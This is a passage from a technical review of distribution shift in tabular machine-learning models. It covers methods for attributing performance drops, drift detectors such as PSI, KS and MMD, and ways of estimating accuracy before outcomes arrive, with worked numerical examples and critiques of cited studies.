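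Partial overlap causes a problem that is harder to see, because a few rows can determine the result. This happens when the second classifier separates old from new rows almost perfectly, so that most rows get a weight near zero. Analysts can check for it by computing (Σw)²/Σw², the number of equally weighted rows that would carry about as much information. This number would probably be low for the churn data from before and after the "buy one, get two free" campaign, because the old data contained no comparable offers.

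The procedure also applies only to losses that are averages over single rows, which excludes AUROC because it compares pairs of rows. A firm can still recompute measures like AUROC on reweighted rows. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk* (Wang, 2026) does this for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which lenders often use. KS is the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of good and bad borrowers, so a higher value means better separation. Wang first uses a bootstrap to check that the drop in KS is larger than sampling noise, then removes products that exist in only one period, adjusts the shares of the other products, and finally reweights the inputs. Wang counts only the drop that remains after these steps as evidence against the model.

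In one simulation, a high-risk group grew from 35% to 75% of borrowers and KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting the old data to match the new mix gave a KS of 20.7%, so the change in mix explained the fall. In another, the input distribution stayed the same while the model's separation worsened, and reweighting explained none of the drop. However, the classifier that distinguished old from new rows had an AUROC of 0.644 here, when it should have been near 0.5. Wang calls this close to uninformative, but it suggests that the classifier had overfitted. Such errors can distort the weights, and they end up in the unexplained part of the drop, which is attributed to the model.

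### What WhyShift found

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used the method of Cai and colleagues to find which kind of shift is more common in real tables. Three of the five datasets in their benchmark, WhyShift, come from the US census and cover income, changes of address and public health insurance. The other two cover the severity of road accidents and the length of taxi rides. Liu and colleagues trained 22 methods with 200 configurations each on various pairs of a source (the training population) and a target (the test population), more than 86,000 model configurations in total. They decomposed the performance drop of the best XGBoost model in each pair and highlighted seven pairs.

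| Source and target | Accuracy lost (points) | Share from changed relation | R² between source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income: California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Change of address: Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Taxi rides: New York City, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Public insurance: Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Accidents: California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
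| Public insurance: New York 2010, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income: mostly young, mostly older (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

Concept shifts, which Liu and colleagues call Y|X-shifts, were the most prevalent. The paper reports that among 169 pairs that lost more than eight points of accuracy, concept shift accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2%, but elsewhere it gives the share as 80%. The count of 169 is also doubtful, because it appears to be the number of all natural pairs in the benchmark. These include the New York pair, which lost only 6.4 points, so fewer pairs probably met the eight-point threshold. The pairs are also not independent. For example, all 50 income pairs have California as their source.

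The finding mainly concerns differences between places. Liu and colleagues found a prominent covariate shift in natural data only when they compared different years, the comparison that matters most to a firm with an ageing model. One insurance dataset from one state is too little evidence to conclude that changes over time usually involve a prominent covariate shift, but it is a reason not to apply the 80% or 87% figure to such changes.

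Label shift may also cause some of the drop attributed to a changed relation between features and label. High incomes, for instance, are much rarer in Puerto Rico than in California. Label shift alters P(Y|X) too, as in the earlier fraud example, and the decomposition has no separate term for it. Liu and colleagues suspect missing features, such as economic conditions that differ from place to place.

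The last column of the table gives R² for the relationship between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, where 1 means perfectly linear and 0 means no linear relationship. Earlier research had reported a pattern known as "accuracy on the line", in which out-of-distribution accuracy rises almost linearly with in-distribution accuracy. R² was highest in the two pairs where the mix mattered most, and between 0.038 and 0.511 in the other five. Among those five, however, R² did not fall as the share of concept shift rose, and the taxi pair had both the largest share and the highest R². Seven pairs chosen for their variety can't establish that concept shift weakens the link, but they do show that the best model on familiar data may be a poor choice for a new population.

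Liu and colleagues then looked for the groups of people for whom the relation between inputs and outcome had changed most. They trained one model on California's data and another on Puerto Rico's, weighting both towards the inputs the two populations share. They then trained a shallow decision tree to predict the absolute difference between the two models' predictions, which divided people into groups with readable descriptions. With XGBoost, one group with a large difference was college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education. With a neural network, the corresponding group was described by education and working hours but not occupation, so the exact boundaries depend on the model.

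### Tracing a drop to a feature or a data fault

A model may ignore some of the inputs whose distributions have changed, so listing those inputs does not explain a performance drop. In *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, Kulinski and Inouye (2023) describe the change more informatively by looking for a simple rule that turns the old data into something like the new data. The rule might move only a few features, or move each cluster of customers a fixed distance. Such a rule can help an analyst recognise an event behind the change, but it does not measure the effect on performance.

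Zhang and colleagues attribute the lost performance itself by calculating what the model's loss would be if only some of the processes that generate the data had changed. Their method requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. In their example, a model predicts Y as a fixed multiple of X. The average of X may rise and raise Y, or the average of Y may rise and raise X. The model's squared error can change by the same amount in both cases, so the graph is needed to identify which variable caused the change. Analysts are unlikely to have a reliable causal graph for a churn table with 368 features.

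Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, do without the graph. Their method, SGShift, leaves the old model unchanged and learns a correction from new rows with known outcomes:

new score(x) = old score(x) + δ₁x₁ + … + δₚxₚ

A penalty on the size of the coefficients δ sets many of them to zero, and the features with nonzero coefficients are the possible causes of the drop. One variant adds a synthetic copy of each feature, made to have no link to the outcome. It keeps a feature only if it is clearly more useful than its copy, which limits the number of features wrongly flagged as causes.

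Lyu and colleagues tested SGShift on three medical datasets after altering the effect of randomly chosen features, so they knew which ones had changed. They used AUROC to measure how well each method ranked changed features above unchanged ones. The SGShift variant with synthetic copies averaged between 0.82 and 0.99, depending on the group of tests, and WhyShift's decision-tree method averaged between 0.52 and 0.76. The test design favoured SGShift, because the artificial changes had much the same form as its correction, and the tree method looks for groups of people rather than ranking features.

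In each of 87 pairs of states in which an income model had lost performance, SGShift recovered the loss with a correction that used fewer than half of the features. This doesn't prove that the selected features were the ones whose effect had changed, since one of two correlated features can stand in for the other.

Singh and colleagues used their method, SHIFT, to find a data fault. A model for predicting unplanned hospital readmissions lost 6.1% in accuracy when they moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many poor and uninsured patients. SHIFT first tests whether any sufficiently large group of patients has lost an unacceptable amount of accuracy. It found one that made up 41.8% of the new patients and had lost 15.4%. It then tests which features could explain the loss. The number of emergency department visits was the leading candidate for both the changed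 mix of patients and the changed relation between features and readmission. When they inspected the data extraction, they found that the two hospitals had extracted this feature differently.

SHIFT's first stage reports a problem if the data contradict the hypothesis that no group is badly affected, whereas its second stage lists a feature if the data fail to contradict the hypothesis that the feature explains the loss. With little data, the second stage may therefore list many features that don't explain the loss. The first stage can also miss real problems. In simulations with 8,000 rows from each population, it detected a changed relation in an affected group in 56% of datasets and a changed mix in 94%.

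### Which remedy each diagnosis supports

Several of these studies also tried the repair that their diagnosis suggested.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A feature has a different meaning in the new data | Correct the data extraction | In the hospital case, the effect of the changed mix was no longer significant (Singh and colleagues) |
| Familiar but harder cases are more common | Reweight the old rows to match the new mix | Accuracy rose from 69% to 80% in the test with too many young people (Cai and colleagues) |
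| New cases were rare or absent in training | Collect outcomes for such cases | Accuracy rose from 66% to 73% in the test with only young people (Cai and colleagues) |
| The relation changed because a feature is missing | Add the feature | Accuracy rose from 61% to 70% in Maryland with education (Cai and colleagues), and from 71.8% to 79.7% in Puerto Rico with English proficiency (Liu and colleagues) |
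| The relation changed for a particular group | Collect new outcomes from that group | 250 rows from the group helped more than 250 random rows from Puerto Rico (Liu and colleagues) |

Correcting a data fault is the best-justified response to a performance drop, because engineers can confirm the fault by reading the extraction code. They need the statistical test only to narrow down where to look.

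Reweighting is easy to apply because it needs the new inputs but not their outcomes, but the evidence for it is mixed. When Lyu and colleagues reweighted training data for the changed mix in their medical datasets, they recovered at most 15% of the lost performance and sometimes made it worse. Reweighting the old data worked well in the census test, even though the decomposition had attributed 5.2 of the 7.5 lost points to cases that were rare in training, which would suggest collecting new data instead. This result supports Cai and colleagues' warning that the division between the two mix terms may not be meaningful.

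Adding a feature produced large gains, but the diagnosis does not show which feature is missing. Cai and colleagues knew that education was missing because they had removed it. Liu and colleagues guessed that language mattered in Puerto Rico, but adding the same feature did not significantly improve results when they applied the California model to South Dakota.

A changed relation is the least useful finding for deciding what a firm should do, because it does not show that a better model is possible. If customers in segment B have simply become less predictable, a model trained on their latest outcomes may also be wrong about nearly 40% of them. Liu and colleagues measure the room for improvement with relative regret, which is the old model's loss on the new data divided by the lowest loss any model of the same type could achieve there, minus 1. If the best such model had an error rate of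 38% in segment B, the old model's relative regret would be only about 5%, and retraining would help little.

It is also unclear whether a firm should update the model for everyone or only for the affected group. Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on a model for predicting public health insurance, trained in Nebraska and applied in Louisiana. The original model had an AUROC of 0.692. Full retraining raised it to 0.730 (95% interval 0.710–0.750), and an update limited to the affected group and its demographic features raised it to 0.748 (0.728–0.768). The intervals for the two updates overlap, so the advantage of the limited update is uncertain.

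A remedy for one kind of shift can create the other. Cai and colleagues examined a neural network trained to represent old and new satellite images so similarly that a classifier could not easily tell them apart. Compared with ordinary training, this method reduced the accuracy lost to the changed mix of representations from 7.4 points to 1.7, but increased the accuracy lost to a changed relation between representation and outcome from about zero to 5.3 points.

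## Detecting changes in inputs and scores

Analysts need outcomes from the new period to distinguish a change in the mix of customers from a change in the relation between features and outcomes. Until these outcomes arrive, a firm can watch the new customers' features and scores, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes as common practice. Comparing them with the old data can show that the feature distribution P(X) or the score distribution has changed, but it does not show whether the model has become worse.

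### The population stability index

Banks mostly use the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides the scores, or the values of one feature, into bands and compares the share of old customers in each band, q_b, with the share of new customers, p_b:

PSI = Σ_b (p_b − q_b) ln(p_b/q_b)

The two factors in each term have the same sign, so every change adds to the total. Suppose the shares of a lender's customers in three score bands change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%.

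| Score band | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new/old) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.063 |

The PSI depends on how customers are divided into bands. Merging the medium and high bands lowers it to 0.041 for the same customers. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) points out that the index becomes infinite if a band has customers in only one of the two periods. A common fix is to leave such bands out of the sum, but this can hide the most extreme changes. If every customer in the high band disappeared and the others kept their proportions, the shares would be 62.5/37.5/0%, and the PSI without the empty band would be only 0.045.

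Analysts should check features as well as scores, because changes in two features can cancel out in the average score. One change may lower applicants' predicted risk while the other raises it, and an analyst who checks only the average will miss both.

### Where the 0.1 and 0.25 thresholds come from

By custom, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean the model needs rebuilding. The lender's 0.063 therefore counts as stable. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to E. M. Lewis's 1994 book *Introduction to Credit Scoring*, where they accompany an example rather than a statistical test. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) notes that people use them without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss real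 changes.

Potgieter and colleagues simulated how often the PSI reaches 0.25, using a million samples for each setting. The old population was split equally across the bands, and the new one either matched it or differed from it by a true PSI of 0.1.

| New customers | No change, 5 bands | No change, 10 bands | True PSI 0.1, 5 bands | True PSI 0.1, 10 bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 54.6% |
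| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

The false alarms in small samples have a simple explanation. With n new customers, B bands and no change, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, so the average PSI is about (B − 1)/n. For 50 customers in 10 bands that is 0.18, well inside the range that calls for an investigation. (This treats the old shares as exact. If they come from a sample of the same size, the average roughly doubles.)

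Potgieter and colleagues also count the low rates in the bottom row as a failure, which seems harsh. In a large sample the PSI settles near its true value, here 0.1, and under the customary rule that value only warrants an investigation. The weakness of the 0.25 threshold in large samples is that it may not match the size of change that matters for a particular model, and a lender can't tell from the index whether it does.

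### Three other detectors

Like the lenders' KS statistic, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, but it compares old customers with new ones. In the example, the share of customers in the low band falls from 50% to 40%, and the share in the low and medium bands together falls from 80% to 70%, so the largest gap is 0.10. The test converts this gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large if the distribution had not changed. It needs values with a natural order, so it doesn't suit a column such as application channel (branch, online or phone).

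The KS test also examines one column at a time, so it can miss changes in how columns relate to each other. For example, if young customers move from the city to the countryside and equally many old customers move the other way, the overall distributions of age and location stay the same, even though city customers are now older on average and countryside customers younger.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such changes because it compares whole rows. It requires a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two rows are:

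MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If the distribution is unchanged, an old row is on average as similar to a new row as to another old row, and MMD² is zero. For the score bands, suppose the kernel k is 1 if two customers share a band and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then 0.38 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.02. To test whether this is larger than expected by chance, analysts shuffle the "old" and "new" labels many times and recompute MMD² each time. MMD² has no natural unit and depends heavily on the kernel. If the kernel is based on distance, recording income in dollars rather than thousands of dollars can make every other feature irrelevant.

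A classifier trained to tell old rows from new ones, like the one Cai and colleagues used to weight rows, can also detect changes in whole rows. If its accuracy is near 50% on equal numbers of held-back old and new rows, it cannot distinguish them. In the example, the best rule guesses "old" for the low band and "new" for the high band, and is right 55% of the time. The overlap, which du Pisanie and colleagues recommend for its simplicity, is the sum over bands of the smaller of the two shares. It is 90% here, and the best possible accuracy is always 1 minus half the overlap.

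The classifier's accuracy is misleading when a column identifies the period but is unrelated to the outcome. If order numbers increase over time, a classifier can separate two years almost perfectly by order number alone, even if the customers in both years are exactly alike.

### Trivial changes and false alarms

Banks may score millions of customers a month, and with so many rows a significance test will detect almost any change. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a customer base that goes from 50% to 50.5% male, in samples of 100,000. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15% when it treats the old share as exact, and about 2.5% when it allows for sampling error in both periods. The change is significant either way, but hardly any lender would care about it. The smallest detectable gap shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so with 100 times as many customers, a gap one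 tenth as large is significant. The lender's PSI of 0.063 has a p-value of about 21% with 50 new customers and far below one in a billion with 1,000.

It is better to test whether the change exceeds some tolerance. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes a commercial monitoring service whose tests measure how likely the new data would be if they came from a distribution within a chosen distance of the old one. Potgieter and colleagues also propose a test with a tolerance, but recommend shrinking it as the sample grows. For a bank portfolio of 10,000 customers in 20 bands, the tolerance was about 15 customers in a band of 500. The result was a recommendation to rebuild the model when the bands held between 440 and 572 customers and the PSI was 0.0045, so shrinking the tolerance largely brings back the problem of flagging trivial changes. A fixed tolerance,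 such as five percentage points in any band, would avoid this, provided that someone knows how much change the model can stand.

Testing many features also produces false alarms by chance. The churn table of Duan and colleagues has 368 features. Testing each one at the 5% level would produce an average of about 18 false alarms per round when nothing has changed. Model Monitor analyses data in hourly batches, which would bring the total to about 440 a day. Because features are correlated, the false alarms would tend to occur together, which makes them look like real changes.

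The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each feature then needs a p-value below 0.014% to raise an alarm, and the chance of any false alarm in a round is at most 5%. But this makes real changes harder to detect in small samples, and it doesn't prevent alarms about real but trivial changes in large ones. A firm can also run a single test on the whole table, or limit the alarms to the features its model relies on most.

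### Harmful changes that inputs barely show

Pure concept shift leaves P(X) unchanged, so the inputs contain no information about it. A detector that uses only the inputs therefore raises an alarm no more often than its false-alarm rate, however sophisticated it is and however many rows it has.

Nigenda and colleagues describe a loan-approval model trained when interest rates were higher. As rates fell, monthly payments fell too, so the same income could support a larger loan. The old model would then reject too many applicants, even if their incomes and the amounts they asked for were the same as before. The monitoring service detected the problem from the model's F score, which combines precision and sensitivity and so can only be calculated once outcomes are known. Du Pisanie and colleagues similarly note that inflation can make customers in arrears less able to repay while the inputs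 to a model predicting repayment remain stable.

Label shift may change the inputs only slightly. In the earlier card-payment example, the fraud rate tripled, but the PSI for the foreign-address feature was only about 0.001.

Leest and colleagues note that a fault that empties a whole group of columns may do little harm, while a short delay in updating one important feature may do a lot. When applied to inputs, none of the four detectors accounts for how the model uses each feature.

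### Eight tasks in the same pandemic

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) tested whether input detectors can tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. Lee used SALT, a dataset of enterprise sales and supply-chain records, for eight tasks in which a model predicts one field of an order, such as the payment terms, from the other fields. The models were LightGBM classifiers trained on records from before February 2020.

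Lee measured the damage through conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a single one. The set should contain the true outcome with a chosen frequency, here 90%. The share of rows for which it does is known as coverage. Lee's version works as follows:

1. Hold back some rows with known outcomes for calibration.
2. For each of these rows, rank the possible outcomes from most to least probable according to the model, and add up the probabilities down to and including the true outcome.
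3. Find the threshold that 90% of these totals do not exceed.
4. For a new row, include every outcome whose running total does not exceed the threshold.

For example, if the threshold is 0.90 and the outcomes have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two outcomes, whose running totals are 0.60 and 0.85. Even for a poor model, the method guarantees at least 90% coverage on average if the calibration rows and the new row are exchangeable. Exchangeable means that every order of arrival is equally likely, which is no longer true under distribution shift.

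Lee calibrated on half of the records from February to July 2020, then measured coverage on the other half and on records from after July. The table shows averages over 50 models per task that differed only in their random seed.

| Field to predict | Possible values | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 |
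| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 |
| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

MMD, PSI and a classifier trained to distinguish old rows from new ones each signalled a shift on all eight tasks. Their results had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage, so they were nearly useless for finding the three tasks where the predictions had collapsed.

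The unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems. Lee set the PSI threshold for a shift at 0.002, a fiftieth of the usual 0.1, and with at least 88,000 test rows per task, any significance test would probably have detected a shift. The correlation of 0.19 is also very uncertain, since with eight tasks its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8.

The design gives a better reason to accept the conclusion. Five of the tasks, including the three worst and the sales office, have the same number of rows and the same average KS statistic, so they appear to share their inputs. A detector that uses only those inputs must give all five the same result, yet their losses ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 points. Results also varied with the random seed. For the shipping point, half of the 50 models kept coverage of about 90% or more, but coverage for others was low enough to bring the average down to 72.7%.

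Monitoring the model's confidence would also have misled the firm. On the three worst tasks, the predicted probabilities became more concentrated on a few outcomes after July, which normally suggests higher confidence.

Lee proposes measuring the model instead, by the share of total SHAP importance held by its most important feature. Across the eight tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage. A model that relies heavily on one feature is plausibly more fragile, but the evidence is weak. Lee tried five versions of the measure and only this one was significant, and for random forests the correlation was 0.30. Adding eight outside datasets gave a correlation of 0.85, but four of those had no real shift, so their models would have kept their coverage whatever the share was.

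Lee also tried retraining every quarter on the three worst tasks. Coverage for the shipping condition rose by 18.9 points, with a p-value of 0.036. The Holm correction for three tests raises this to 0.11, so chance remains a reasonable explanation. Coverage for payment terms rose by 15.5 points, which was not significant, and coverage for the sales group rose from 0.0% to 2.2%. Each result comes from a single random seed, although the main experiment showed how much results depend on the seed. The experiment therefore does not show whether retraining helps on such tasks.

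### Finding broken data feeds

Input monitoring is much more useful for finding faults in the data pipeline, the programs that collect and prepare a model's inputs. Nigenda and colleagues mention a length that switches from feet to inches, a weight that switches from kilograms to grams, and an age field that a lender makes optional after training a model on data that always included it. Such faults often cause no error message, and the model keeps producing scores. But they tend to be large and sudden, and an engineer can confirm them without waiting for outcomes.

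Many input changes can be detected without a statistical test. Model Monitor checks whether columns are missing or new, whether values have the right type, how many values are missing and whether unfamiliar categories have appeared. Nigenda and colleagues describe a case in which an operator could infer from an alert about the number of columns that another service had stopped converting a categorical column into separate yes-or-no columns. Reversing that service's latest update may be the quickest fix.

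Distribution tests are useful when the faulty values look valid. Leest and colleagues give the example of a churn model for a music-streaming service, whose activity features come from joining a table of users to a table of events. If the identifiers stop matching for some users, the join fails and the pipeline records their activity as zero. Suppose 10% of users normally have no activity and the join fails for a random half of all users. The share with zero activity rises to 55%, and the PSI for "zero or not" is about 1.08, more than four times the customary threshold for rebuilding a model.

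Rebuilding the model would be the wrong response, though. Users who actually listen less are more likely to leave, while users whose events went missing are no more likely to leave than before. Both cause the same fall in recorded activity, so the PSI can't distinguish them. Engineers can tell them apart if they also record the share of users the join matched and when each source table was last updated.

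## Tracking performance when outcomes arrive late

Engineers can use a log of failed joins to find what broke, but they need outcomes to measure how many more predictions are now wrong. Until outcomes arrive, a firm can only estimate the model's performance, and every estimate depends on an assumption about what has changed.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Suppose a churn model gives four customers probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, and predicts churn for anyone above 0.5. If the probabilities are calibrated, the four predictions have chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 of being right. The third is 0.7 because the model predicts that this customer will stay. The expected accuracy is the average of these chances, 75%. Precision and sensitivity can be estimated in a similar way. The three flagged customers include 2.3 expected churners, out of 2.6 among all four, so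 precision is about 77% (2.3/3) and sensitivity about 88% (2.3/2.6).

*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) uses this approach to estimate F1 scores and lists the approach's two main assumptions as calibrated probabilities and no concept drift. If concept drift occurs, the approach may underestimate how much performance has changed.

The probabilities have to be calibrated on the new data, and a change in the mix of customers alone can prevent that. Suppose a model is 80% confident about every customer, but is right about 90% of those who joined through the website and 70% of those who joined through an advert. If the groups are the same size, the model is calibrated overall. If advert customers grow to 80% of the total, the model's accuracy falls to 74% while its average confidence stays at 80%. Recalibrating on old data may not help. *Distribution-free binary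 classification* (2020) simulated a covariate shift in which a random forest had a calibration error of 0.023 on the new data. Recalibration that ignored the shift raised the error to 0.047, while recalibration that accounted for the shift lowered it to 0.017.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a method that doesn't take the probabilities at face value. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) works as follows:

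1. Measure the model's accuracy on held-out old rows, say 80%.
2. Find the confidence level that 80% of those rows exceed, say 0.7.
3. Estimate accuracy on the new data as the share of new rows above 0.7.

If only 74% of new rows exceed the threshold, ATC estimates accuracy at 74%. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model can be overconfident throughout without changing this estimate, because only the order of the confidences matters. ATC assumes that the share of new rows above the old threshold still equals the accuracy. Garg and colleagues prove that this holds for a simple artificial shift. They also show that ATC can overestimate accuracy if new cases lie closer to the boundary between the two outcomes than old ones did.

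The tests of ATC covered images and text, but not tables. On naturally shifted versions of the ImageNet photo collection, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. The errors were much larger when the new images contained unfamiliar subtypes of each class. On one such dataset, they were 18.3 points for ATC and 29.9 for average confidence. Tabular models face a similar situation when a firm enters a new market.

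Measures other than accuracy, such as sensitivity and precision, matter for rare outcomes like fraud but may be harder to estimate. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports errors in estimates of both on shifted, imbalanced images. In one comparison, the average error was 40.2 points for raw confidence, 17.1 for ATC and 8.5 for a version of ATC that treats each class separately.

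### Weighting old outcomes

Importance weighting uses the known outcomes of old rows instead of the model's confidence. An analyst weights each old row by how common its inputs are now relative to before, then computes the weighted accuracy. In the example above, website customers fell from 50% to 20% of the total, so their old rows get a weight of 0.4, and advert customers' rows get 1.6. The weighted accuracy is 74%, which matches the true accuracy. The method works only if P(Y|X) has not changed and every kind of new customer also appears in the old data.

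Under label shift, the analyst has to infer the new outcome frequencies from the inputs or scores, then weight each row by the ratio of its outcome's new frequency to its old one. This can give a very different error estimate from weighting for covariate shift, even on the same data. In the earlier fraud example, the share of payments with a foreign address rose from 4.4% to 5.1%, which either kind of shift could explain equally well. The fraud rate has risen from 1% to about 1.1% if this was a covariate shift, but to 3% if it was a label shift. Fraud is never more likely than not given the address alone, so a model that uses only the address classifies every payment as honest, and its error rate equals the fraud rate, either about 1.1% or 3%.

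*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) assumes a "sparse joint shift", in which the joint distribution of the outcome and a few features may change, but the distribution of the other features given these stays the same. This allows the features and the outcome to shift at once, but it excludes arbitrary changes in P(Y|X).

### What unlabelled data cannot show

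Like input detectors, methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data cannot detect an arbitrary concept shift. Suppose two banks have the same old records, the same model and the same kinds of new applicant. The relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged at the first bank, where the model is 85% accurate, but every outcome has reversed at the second, where it is 15% accurate. Without new outcomes, any method would on average give both banks the same estimate.

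Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, if the model could be any classifier, its accuracy on new data can be determined only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine the new P(Y|X) uniquely. For example, two classifiers might differ only on customers in one small segment, where one always predicts churn and the other never does. The difference between their accuracies, divided by the segment's share of customers, equals the segment's churn rate minus its retention rate. Anyone who could estimate the accuracy of every classifier could therefore work out the new churn rate in every segment, and so build the best possible model without any new outcomes.

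Performance estimates based on a model's confidence can still be useful, because many real shifts lower both confidence and accuracy. But a firm can't tell from unlabelled data whether its own shift does this, and the shifts in the three worst tasks in Lee's experiment did not.

### Reproducing known faults on old data

Firms often know more about their data pipelines than about their customers. Leest and colleagues use this knowledge to estimate both a model's present performance and how much each possible repair would improve it. Their method has five steps:

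1. Use pipeline records, such as the share of failed joins or the age of a stored table, to identify which operations have changed.
2. Reproduce these faults on old rows with known outcomes, for example by deleting the same share of ages and filling the gaps with the same default.
3. Weight the old rows to match the new mix of customers, using only data that the faults have not affected.
4. Run the model on the altered rows and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. This gives the estimate of present performance.
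5. Repeat the test without one of the faults. The improvement is the estimated gain from repairing it.

In a preliminary experiment with a churn model for a music-streaming service, ordinary weighting estimated the model's F1 score well when users' behavior really changed but poorly when the data were wrong. When users became less active, weighting had an average error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming that nothing had changed. When a failed join recorded half of the users as inactive, its error was 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change, because it treated the affected users as if they had really stopped listening.

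The main experiments used 12 TableShift datasets, plus data on trip durations, loan defaults and the streaming service's churn. Leest and colleagues added simulated faults to the shifts already present in the data and tested linear models, LightGBM and neural networks. The table shows the AUROC results when the fault was missing data, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | TableShift | Churn | Loan default |
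|---|---|---|---|
| Error if one assumes no change | 2.96 | 15.08 | 2.80 |
| Error with weighting alone | 2.83 | 7.06 | 2.12 |
| Error with faults and weighting combined | 1.86 | 5.47 | 1.15 |
| Average size of the true repair gain | 1.63 | 1.81 | 1.19 |
| Error in the estimated repair gain | 0.39 | 1.10 | 0.37 |

The combined method was the most accurate in most comparisons, but for the F1 score on loan defaults with missing data, assuming no change gave a smaller error (2.90 points, compared with 3.39). Its error on churn was still large at 5.5 points, about as much as the total loss in the neural network of Duan and colleagues after the "buy one, get two free" campaign. Estimates of the gain from repair were more reliable on the TableShift and loan data than on churn, where the typical error was over half of the typical gain.

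These results are probably optimistic because the main experiments assumed that engineers had correctly identified every simulated fault. In a further test with four simultaneous faults, the average error grew as engineers identified fewer of them.

Leest and colleagues also followed the churn model over twelve weeks with five simulated faults. In week 6, a failed join affected a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have gained little. A wrong mapping of payment methods mattered most. In week 9, the best repair by far was to correct the units of monetary amounts. The method identified this repair as the best, whereas a version without weighting estimated that it would do slight harm. In week 12, updating the out-of-date activity data would have lowered the F1 score. Rankings like these could help engineers work on the most damaging alert rather than the most conspicuous one.

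The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the churn rate nearly doubled from the week before. The fall occurred even without the simulated faults, and its cause is unknown. Since outcomes take 37 days to arrive, the firm would not have known those for week 8 until after the twelve weeks were over.

### Correcting an estimate with audited outcomes

If a firm can learn a few outcomes early, it can use them to correct a doubtful estimate of its model's error rate. Suppose a bank estimates that its fraud model is wrong about 8% of all payments, and investigators then audit a random sample. The model is wrong about 12% of the audited payments, but the bank's method had estimated 9%. The method was 3 points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all payments is 8% + (12% − 9%) = 11%.

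The corrected estimate is right on average, even if the original method is poor, as long as the audited payments are a random sample. If investigators choose suspicious payments to audit, the correction may not apply to the rest.

A good method makes the corrected estimate more precise. Suppose a bank audits 200 payments, has 10,000 others, and uses a method that flags payments on which it expects the model to be wrong. The model is wrong about 24 of the audited payments, and the method flags 18, including 15 of those 24. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, compared with 2.3 points from the audits alone. Without the method, the bank would need about 350 audits to match that precision. But if the method flagged payments at random, only about 2 of the 18 would be real errors, and the standard error would rise to about 3.1 points. The bank would then get a more precise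 result by ignoring the method, or by multiplying both of its estimates (the 8% and the 9%) by the same number below 1, which reduces their influence without introducing bias.

### Repeated checks and false alarms

Checking a model repeatedly makes false alarms more likely, just as testing many features at once does. If nothing is wrong, twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one false alarm. Weekly tests on accumulating data overlap, so the probability rises more slowly, but it keeps rising as long as the firm keeps testing. The Bonferroni correction would prevent this but would again make real deterioration harder to detect.

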